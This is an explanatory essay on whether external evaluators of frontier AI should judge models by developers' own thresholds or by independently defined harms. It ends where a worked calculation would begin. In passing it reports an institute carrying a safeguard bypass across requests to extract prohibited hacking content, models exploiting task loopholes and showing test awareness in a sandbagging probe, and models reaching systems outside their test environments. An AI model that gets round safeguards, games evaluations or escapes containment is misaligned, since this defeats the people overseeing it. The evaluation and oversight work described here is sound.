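# Whether external AI evaluators should test against developers' own thresholds or independently defined harms

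## What an external evaluation compares a model with

External evaluators are organisations outside an AI developer that test its models or review its safety work. Some are government institutes, and others are non-profits, firms or academic groups. Most of their work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. An evaluator may test whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network or coach a beginner through laboratory work that could produce a weapon. It may also test how well a developer's safeguards prevent people from misusing a model or prevent the model itself from causing harm.

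A test score does not show by itself whether a model is too dangerous to release. To decide that, somebody has to compare the score with a criterion, such as a level of capability or risk that counts as too high. Many developers have published such levels for their own models. Legislatures, government institutes, standards bodies and evaluators can set them too, and the verdict on a model may depend on whose level the evaluator uses.

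### Who the evaluators are

Two government evaluators come up most often. One is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The other is CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which nine countries and the European Union work on shared ways of measuring advanced AI. According to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the network dates from November 2024 and was formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

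The field is small outside government. The evaluators in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) include METR, which estimates the length of tasks an AI agent can finish on its own, and SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and Irregular tests their hacking skills.

Developers largely decide how much these groups see. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few had earlier or deeper access, usually under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. Evaluators depended on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. That dependence creates a risk of capture, in which an evaluator or a standard shifts towards the interests of a company or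 government it should be independent of.

A newer arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models, staff or records. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but the company's pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

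### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer sets out which severe risks it tracks, at what level it will act, and what it will then do. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework.

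Most of these documents work in roughly the same way. The developer names a capability that would be dangerous without safeguards, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help in building a biological weapon. This is a declared threshold, a level of capability or risk that triggers safeguards or a halt under the developer's own framework. The developer tests each new model against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then judges the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with them in place. If that risk is still too high, the developer holds the model back. Not every framework has all of these parts. Of the twelve frameworks compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine contained capability thresholds and eight contained conditions for halting development.

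Safety frameworks spread because companies promised governments they would write them. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how it had chosen them, and give examples. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

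The commitments are voluntary, and companies draft the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". Companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their models and their adherence to their own frameworks. According to a closing note, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but the note doesn't specify who should be able to do so.

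At the same summit in Seoul, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, including when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The summit therefore produced commitments to both company and government thresholds.

The number of developers with safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, listed six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. Developers also keep revising their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, from 1.0 in 2023 to 3.4. The frameworks have also gained legal weight, as the European Union and California now treat them as instruments of accountability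 (Zhu, *Silent Revision*, 2026).

### Five choices inside every evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, describes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* how those developers build a capability test. They start with a broad domain of risk, and specialists then write out how the harm might come about. The developer designs tests from that account and compares the results with capabilities it specified in advance. The procedure involves five choices: which harm, which threat scenario, what threshold, which test, and who judges the results. Either the developer or an outsider can make each choice.

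Developers' frameworks concentrate on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. External evaluators may start with other harms. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also examine emotional dependence on AI and AI's role in self-harm, a category they found only partly covered in company policies. A developer can also steer evaluators towards subjects it chooses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had named four areas for outside review, though OpenAI also wrote that assessors should be able to "identify risks we may have missed".

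A **threat scenario** describes a path from a model's capability to a real harm, naming the actor, the steps and the outcome. The word "cyberattack" covers very different scenarios, such as a state's hacking unit attacking a power grid or a teenager extorting a dental practice. An internal safety group at OpenAI approves the scenarios behind the company's thresholds, but outsiders have written scenarios too. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI invited biologists and other specialists to try their own biological scenarios from beginning to end and score how far a novice could get with the model's help. The specialists were still testing OpenAI's claim about help to novices.

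An external evaluation can compare a model with the developer's declared threshold or with an independent harm definition, in which someone other than the developer sets out which harm is unacceptable and at what level. Either can be expressed as a capability ("the model can do X") or as a risk ("the chance of harm Y must not rise by more than Z"). Capabilities are easier to test, but risk is closer to what people want to limit. Estimating risk requires assumptions about attackers, defences and the number of people who will try to cause the harm.

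The choice of test, including how it is run and scored, can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives two examples. When UK AISI raised a model's budget in simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, initial results suggested that the model could handle tasks of about 13 hours. The figure fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting loopholes in the tasks.

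OpenAI distinguishes an evaluation, which is a particular test, from an assessment, which is a broader judgement of whether the evidence supports a claim. An external evaluator may supply the test and leave the judgement to the company. In its 2025 account, OpenAI described independent results as a supplement to the evaluations under its own framework, and it reviewed and approved assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. SecureBio, by contrast, keeps control of the analysis and write-up in its public reports. Developers may mark business secrets for removal but may not cut unfavourable findings. Even then, a published judgement stops a release only if the developer or a government acts on it.

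"Independent" can therefore mean several things. SecureBio follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. The standard's principles cover access, funding, methods, interpretation and disclosure in detail, but they do not specify who decides how much capability is dangerous. An evaluator could use independent methods and follow every principle, yet still measure a model against a threshold that the developer set.

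External evaluations range from compliance reviews to open-ended evaluations. A compliance review checks whether a developer did what its own safety framework says, so the developer has already made nearly all the choices. In an open-ended evaluation, the evaluator chooses the risks, methods and criteria.

### The Forum's three functions of outside assessment

Developers have their own account of what outsiders are for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

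In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's work. It may rerun a test, for example when a model has scored narrowly below a threshold for autonomous AI research. It may ask whether a test measures the right thing, since a hacking exercise can reward skill at puzzles more than skill at attacking systems. Or it may check the whole argument from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe. OpenAI used this form of evaluation in 2025 for gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download. It had tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model to reach the "High" level of OpenAI's own framework. Outside reviewers examined the company's methods and recommended changes, but did not have to decide whether "High" was the right level. OpenAI adopted some of the changes and gave reasons for rejecting the rest.

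Robustness means testing the developer's safety claims by different methods. The assessor picks the tests, or attacks the safeguards as a criminal might. The Forum and OpenAI both call such work "open-ended", meaning that the assessor is free to choose the methods, though the claim being tested is still the developer's. Supplementation means bringing in skills or staff that the developer lacks. A specialist might design a custom test in a field where the company has no expertise, or where the knowledge needed is secret.

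| Choice | Confirmation | Robustness | Supplementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Threat scenario | Developer; the assessor may criticise it | Developer, or the assessor when it attacks safeguards | Often the assessor, as the specialist |
| Threshold | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Test | Developer; the assessor repeats or reviews it | Assessor | Assessor, to meet the developer's need |
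| Verdict | Assessor, on whether the developer's conclusion holds | Assessor, on whether the claim survives | Developer |

The placements in the table are an interpretation, and real projects mix the functions. The threshold row matters here because it does not vary. The Frontier Model Forum set out to describe assessments within developers' frameworks and left aside regulatory compliance and wider auditing, so the row should not be read as a rejection of outside criteria. By contrast, the auditor described by Brundage and colleagues verifies the company's claims and evaluates its systems against its stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The auditor can also define its own criteria.

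### One set of results, two verdicts

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on the threshold. An evaluator gives a model 40 intrusion tasks, each beginning with a one-sentence instruction that a person with no security training could write. Sixteen tasks imitate hardened targets, with up-to-date software and defenders on watch. The other 24 imitate the network of a small company with outdated software. The model completes 14 of the 40 tasks, one against a hardened target and 13 against small-company networks.

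The developer's framework sets its threshold at a model that "automates attacks on hardened targets". That phrase contains no number, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) points out that real frameworks sometimes lack numbers too. Suppose the developer takes the phrase to mean success on at least half of the hardened tasks. The model succeeded on one in 16, or about 6%, so it is well below the threshold and the framework requires no further safeguards.

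An outside body has defined the harm differently. It says a novice using the model should succeed against a small company's network in no more than one attempt in five. Since the instructions take no skill to write, the evaluator treats the 24 small-company tasks as an estimate of a novice's chances. The model fails because it succeeded on 13 of the 24 tasks, or 54%, which is more than two and a half times the limit.

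Both sides counted correctly, and chance is a poor explanation for their disagreement. With so few tasks, the margins of error are wide. Even so, the 95% interval for the hardened targets, about 1% to 28%, is entirely below the developer's 50%, and the interval for the small companies, about 35% to 72%, is entirely above the outsider's 20%. Both intervals were calculated with Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

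Another evaluator, with better tools and a larger budget, might use a method independent of the developer's and raise the score on hardened targets to four in 16. The model would still pass under the developer's threshold, and the danger to small companies would not affect the verdict. Conversely, the developer's own staff could run all 40 tasks and apply the outside body's limit.

The outsider's verdict also has weaknesses. The one-in-five limit is a judgement about how much harm people should tolerate, and someone else might have chosen one in ten. Results from a laboratory task may not carry over to real novices, who give up, make mistakes and get caught. The developer could also object that the limit ignores how often novices already succeed with older tools. These objections are about whether the outside definition is a good one, which its independence does not guarantee.

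### The question and its three answers

Should an external evaluator of a frontier model compare its results with the developer's declared thresholds or with someone else's definition of unacceptable harm?

An external evaluator can test a model against declared thresholds, which the developer has published itself, and report whether the model has crossed them. It can instead use independent definitions, which come from a law, a public body, a standard or the evaluator's own analysis, whether or not the developer agrees with them. The third option is to use both. An evaluator might report the two comparisons side by side, or a government might set a minimum that every developer must meet and have outsiders check any stricter promises the developer has made.

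## The case for testing against developers' own thresholds

A company that publishes a danger threshold has made a promise in front of its customers, staff and governments. If an evaluator finds that a model crossed the threshold and the company did nothing, the company can dispute the evidence but can hardly object to a criterion it chose itself. An evaluator who uses an independent limit has to defend the limit as well as the finding about the model.

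Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) give the fullest defence of such checks in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They expect staff to follow a framework more carefully when they know a reviewer is coming, as research on auditing has found in other industries. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. Some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released, so evidence that a competitor is keeping its promises could also ease the pressure on them to rush out an untested model.

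Defenders of this approach also point out that developers know their systems best. Homewood and colleagues describe a knowledge gap between the people who carry out a safety framework and nearly everyone else, sometimes including the company's own board. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. Developers' greater knowledge is a good reason to start from their account of what a model can do, but a weaker reason to accept their view of how much danger the public should tolerate, which is not a technical matter.

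Governments have not supplied a ready alternative to developers' thresholds. The 27 nations that met in Seoul in 2024 agreed to develop shared thresholds, and legislatures such as California's have begun to define catastrophic harm. But these definitions don't specify which score on a hacking exercise is too high. An evaluator who needs a criterion now can take one from the developer's framework.

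The most practical argument for this approach is that it makes access easier to get. A company that expects outsiders to check its own claims has less to fear from letting them in, and it can agree the scope beforehand. Anthropic's dealings with METR fit this account. Anthropic shared reports with METR for about a year so that METR could review Anthropic's own arguments. Then, in October 2026, it announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access". The narrower reviews may not have led to the wider access, since Anthropic had also just signed a White House accord that called for outside evaluators.

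Finally, a voluntary promise can become a legal duty. California and the European Union already give safety frameworks some legal weight. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* urges policymakers to turn an "emerging consensus" on frontier safety, which US states helped to develop, into a federal framework. On this view, companies and states try out rules first, and national lawmakers can then adopt the ones that work.

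### How a compliance review works

By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues found no practical guidance on how to conduct one, so they worked through the steps.

The reviewer begins by listing every commitment in the safety framework. One option is to grade each commitment as written, for instance as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. This takes little work and is easy for outsiders to follow, but a commitment such as "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report" leaves the reviewer to decide how much feedback is enough.

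The alternative is to translate each commitment into an objective, meaning an outcome that must hold, and then into controls, which are specific measures that someone can check. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use. The objective is that the safety case stays accurate after the model's release. They list five possible controls:

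- two named members of staff monitor the safety case
- the engineer on call has a protocol for escalating incidents
- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback
- staff review the threat model every quarter
- staff meet to discuss the safety case after each release

Each control gets a yes or a no. The company, or a firm it hires, would write these controls and put them in place before the review starts, so the company can influence the checklist as well as the promise.

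Next, the reviewer gathers evidence. Organisation charts and board minutes show who is responsible for what. Internal reports and approval emails show whether a procedure took place, while interviews and walkthroughs can show how staff carry it out. The most sensitive sources are technical, such as system logs, evaluation results and the reviewer's own tests. For the quarterly review in the example, a chart would show who was in charge and a dated report would show that the meeting happened, but the reviewer might need to interview staff to learn that nobody read the report.

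Deeper access makes the findings more reliable but creates security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. They recommend precautions used in other sensitive industries, such as logging every file a reviewer opens and confining documents to a supervised room.

The reviewer then tests a random sample of the controls for each objective and records any deviations and uncertainties. If a promise is too vague to judge, or the company has provided too little information, the reviewer can report that compliance cannot be determined.

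It is still unclear who should do this work. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms high for experience with compliance reviews and low for knowledge of frontier AI. They give evaluation firms such as METR the opposite ratings, so they favour teams that combine the two. They rate consulting firms, among which they include Accenture, low on both. Anthropic has since chosen Accenture as one of its evaluators, alongside METR and SecureBio. Any paid reviewer may go easy on a client it wants to keep, and employees may hold back what they know if they fear retaliation or stand to gain from a launch.

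The last step is the report and the company's response to it. A company might publish nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed account with planned fixes. It might also delay a release until it has fixed the problems. Homewood and colleagues set out three packages of measures, from "minimalist" to "comprehensive". Even in the comprehensive package, the company delays only certain actions, and only until it complies in key areas. It could also choose which of the reviewer's findings to accept.

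### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has published a series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company sets out its argument about how dangerous its models are. The reviews are looser than the procedure above because METR examines that argument and does not check every commitment in the framework, but METR is still assessing Anthropic's own claims and thresholds.

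The series began in October 2025 with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts and agreed with that assessment. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the later model Claude Opus 4.6, METR found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis.

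The next review was much more critical. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. The survey's sample was too small, its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating it completely.

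METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but more evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and there were no public reports of it automating one. Anthropic proposed changes to the report, but METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

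Testing against declared thresholds is meant to catch errors like the miscounted answer. The error is in Anthropic's own document, so it cannot be dismissed as a difference of opinion about acceptable risk. But METR had to use outside evidence to judge the risk itself. A reviewer who relied only on Anthropic's documents could have rejected a conclusion that METR thought was correct.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report led to two further reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all their conclusions.

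The latest is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. This time METR had extensive non-public data as well as the private version of the report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

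In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In public, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

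If the early warning line is a factor of two, as this wording implies, the indicator was 1.5% short of it. METR could raise the possibility that the indicator had crossed the line without first having to argue that two was the right number. Readers of Anthropic's public report would have had little reason to suspect that the result was so close.

Crossing a threshold may reveal little about danger. In the same review, METR judged the catastrophic risk to be low even if the models had passed the threshold. The review appeared 113 days after the date of the models it covered. Part of the delay arises because the reports describe the situation up to a month before publication, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The same commentator noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's governing bodies, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not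 done so.

METR published a broader study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but outsiders still have to take much of its reasoning on trust. An independent criterion would not have solved this problem, because the confidential material was the evidence, not the threshold.

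### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments.

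Under the accord, each company should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
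3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The auditor's task is to judge whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, similarly described the aim as confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend", in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Because the intentions are the company's, an auditor could find that every control works as designed without deciding whether the design is good enough. The clause about hacking names a harm but not the level at which it becomes unacceptable.

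This may help explain why six rivals could sign. Their leaders disagree about how dangerous AI is, and none of them had to accept another's estimate. For the same reason, joining the accord required little of them. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", as Basu (2026) recounted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

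The accord creates no legal requirements, although the signatories acknowledged that writing the measures into law later may make sense. Industry could also set more of the rules. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may allow companies to form a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

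The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when company leaders and the chairs of the administration's AI task force agreed on them, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, by 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The six companies in December included SpaceX in place of xAI.

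The companies must therefore hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the auditors to check. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord also does not define what makes an auditor independent.

### OpenAI's advice on valid tests

A company that accepts the threshold can still dispute the result, arguing that the evaluator used poor tools or that the model gained points by cheating. In its playbook of 29 May 2026, OpenAI advised evaluators to state exactly what claim a test supports and to publish evidence that the result is valid.

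The claim being tested determines how the evaluator should set up the test, especially the harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. To find out whether a model has a capability, an evaluator should use the strongest setup that a skilled user could reasonably build. To compare two models, it should hold the tasks, scoring and budget constant. To test safeguards, it should use the strongest credible attack by the adversaries the safeguards are supposed to stop.

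A model tested with a weak harness can fall below a declared threshold that it would cross with a better one. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated network attacks when the harness condensed earlier parts of the task so the model could keep track of them. UK AISI used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that carried a method of bypassing safeguards from one request to the next. With this harness, the institute got GPT-5.5 to produce prohibited hacking content across the malicious requests OpenAI had provided.

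OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts at an attack, and each attempt costs $50. Even at that low success rate, an attacker would need an average of 50 attempts, or $2,500, to succeed once, which a criminal group could easily afford.

Evaluators should then check for effects that distort scores. A model may exploit a loophole, refuse a task, or have seen the answers in training, and some tasks are broken. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, is the hardest problem to rule out. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead its developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control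 samples. Its good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of how it would act when it did not suspect a test.

Most of this advice applies equally to tests against an independent harm definition. It is particularly useful for testing declared thresholds because OpenAI has publicly described what a sound test looks like, which leaves the company fewer grounds for rejecting a bad result. The advice also gives the developer some influence over the method, since OpenAI shares guidance on getting the best performance from its models and asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test through Codex. The playbook does not settle how outsiders should test a model's tendency to misbehave, which is central to the sabotage risks that METR reviewed at Anthropic.

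### When the company writes its own exam

The main objection to testing against developers' own thresholds is that the company sets the standard it is judged by. It could set a threshold so high that no model will reach it for years, or word a promise too loosely to be broken. Homewood and colleagues concede that vague commitments could set a low bar and turn reviews into a box-ticking exercise. They also distinguish compliance reviews, which a company can pass with an inadequate framework, from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework is good enough to control the risk.

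Defenders can reply that testing exposes weak promises. A reviewer who tries to turn a vague sentence into yes-or-no controls will soon find nothing to check. Homewood and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to point out every commitment that needs clearer wording. They quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions on capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic would comply with that sentence whether it consulted ten experts or none, and a reviewer could say so in a report. Homewood and colleagues recommend that companies replace such lines with conditions under which they must consult someone.

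The reply works less well for promises that are precise but lenient. Suppose the developer in the earlier invented example had set the threshold in its framework at success on half of the hardened targets. A reviewer would find the promise clear and record a pass, because the model succeeded on 6%. Readers could question the 50% limit only if the report included it with the result. In two of the three packages that Homewood and colleagues propose, the public learns at most the overall outcome of the review.

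Testing could also encourage companies to promise less. If an evaluator embarrasses a developer by showing that it broke a strict commitment, the developer can start keeping the commitment or weaken it in the next version of its framework. Weakening it leaves a public record, but the record restrains the company only if someone compares the two versions and customers, investors or lawmakers care about the difference.

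## The case for testing against independently defined harms

Independently defined harms give evaluators a limit that a developer cannot change by rewriting its own safety framework. Supporters also think that the people who would suffer in a disaster should have a say in how much risk is tolerable. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Raman, Madkour and colleagues argue that this decision "cannot be left to industry actors alone". They point out that damage a rich country could withstand might be a catastrophe in a poorer one. They also cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk.

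Developers have a financial interest in setting high thresholds, because they earn the revenue from releasing a model while other people bear much of the harm if a terrorist or criminal misuses it. For this reason, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung conclude in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that regulators have more legitimacy than companies, and better incentives, to set limits that serve society.

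Developers publish little about how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the companies said how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became intolerable. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if it cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but gave no probability. No company described how it set its risk tolerance, and almost none mentioned consulting outsiders. Companies may do more in private, but outsiders can't check a limit that a company hasn't disclosed.

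A shared definition would also make models comparable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from April 2026, when two models completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI's framework had a threshold for hacking, so OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" and added safeguards. Anthropic's framework had no such threshold, so it did not require a response to the more capable model, whereas a common threshold would have required both companies to act.

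Without an independent standard, companies' standards can slip as they measure themselves against each other. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a possible "boiling frog" effect, in which each new model adds only a little risk compared with the models already available. As an illustration, suppose each of five successive models is allowed to raise the chance of an attack by 20% over the one before. The fifth could then raise it to about two and a half times the original level without any developer breaking a rule. Raman and colleagues therefore warn against using existing models as the only baseline.

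### Limits in other hazardous industries

Airlines and nuclear operators do not set their safety limits alone. According to Koessler and colleagues, the US aviation limit for failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely is one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Many industries also have a middle band, in which operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

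*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for a similar public process to set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. No major jurisdiction has yet undertaken one. AI regulators would have less evidence to work from than aviation regulators, who can draw on a long accident record. AI is entering work such as emergency response and medical triage, where society has neither agreed on an acceptable failure rate nor collected the data to derive one.

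The older limits are also less scientific than they look. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their numbers from other industries or countries, and few had systematically weighed costs against benefits. Maritime regulators tried to weigh them, but borrowed the ratio of benefit to risk from aviation. These precedents are good evidence that a public authority can set a limit and make an industry work within it, but they are much less help in choosing the limit for AI.

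### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues call a limit on the likelihood and severity of a harm a risk threshold, and a limit on what a model can do a capability threshold. (Some laws also use compute thresholds, which measure the computing power used in training, but these only help to pick out models that deserve a closer look.)

The same capability can carry very different risks. A model that explains how to make a toxin is more dangerous if many people want to use one, if anyone can get access to the model, or if hospitals are unprepared. A risk threshold accounts for these factors. It can also use one unit, such as expected deaths, for different dangers, so that a limit on cyberattacks is as strict as a limit on biological weapons. Capability thresholds written separately for each danger may unintentionally permit far more risk in one area than in another.

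Koessler and colleagues recommend setting a risk threshold first and using it to work out capability thresholds. They recommend relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model, because capabilities are easier to test. For now, they want risk estimates to inform these decisions but not determine them.

A risk threshold also needs a clear scope. US regulators of rocket launches once had three separate limits, each of 30 in a million, for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the sum of the old ones. An AI limit would likewise have to specify which events count, over what period and where. Otherwise a developer could divide one large risk into several small ones and keep each under the limit.

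### From a harm to a test

An independent definition begins with a harm and a tolerable chance of it, such as a maximum yearly chance of a biological attack with mass casualties. The next step is a threat scenario. Anterola and colleagues describe one in which a person with basic scientific training tries to use a known pathogen. They divide the attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the pathogen, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones, gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If an attacker can complete a stage by several routes, only one has to work, so the chance of success at that stage is higher than for any single route.

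The scenario shows which capability matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice gets the planning right half the time. Even perfect advice on planning could only double the attack's chance of success. If the same novice gets through the laboratory work once in 1,000 tries, a model that raised this to once in 100 would make the attack ten times as likely to succeed. An evaluator should therefore concentrate on the laboratory work. Anterola and colleagues found that existing tests instead mostly measure knowledge and planning, where models already score near the ceiling, and that no test directly measures help with delivery.

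The fourth step is to set a threshold for that capability, such as at most doubling a novice's success rate in the laboratory. The last is to design a test. One option is an uplift study, which compares participants who have the model with participants who have only ordinary sources such as the internet. Suppose 100 people in each group attempt a harmless version of the task, and eight succeed with the model compared with five without it. The model appears to have raised success by a factor of 1.6, which is under the threshold. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 4.7, so the true figure could be well over it. Raman and colleagues say a developer may compare either the average or the upper end of the interval with the threshold, and recommend a larger study when the interval overlaps the threshold. Someone has to choose between these rules before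 the test, because the choice would determine whether this model passes.

Developers already follow similar steps, but Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that developers mostly asked whether a model could cause large-scale harm, without estimating how likely it was to do so.

### How much help is too much

The following calculation shows how a tolerable risk becomes a limit on a model. All of its numbers are invented.

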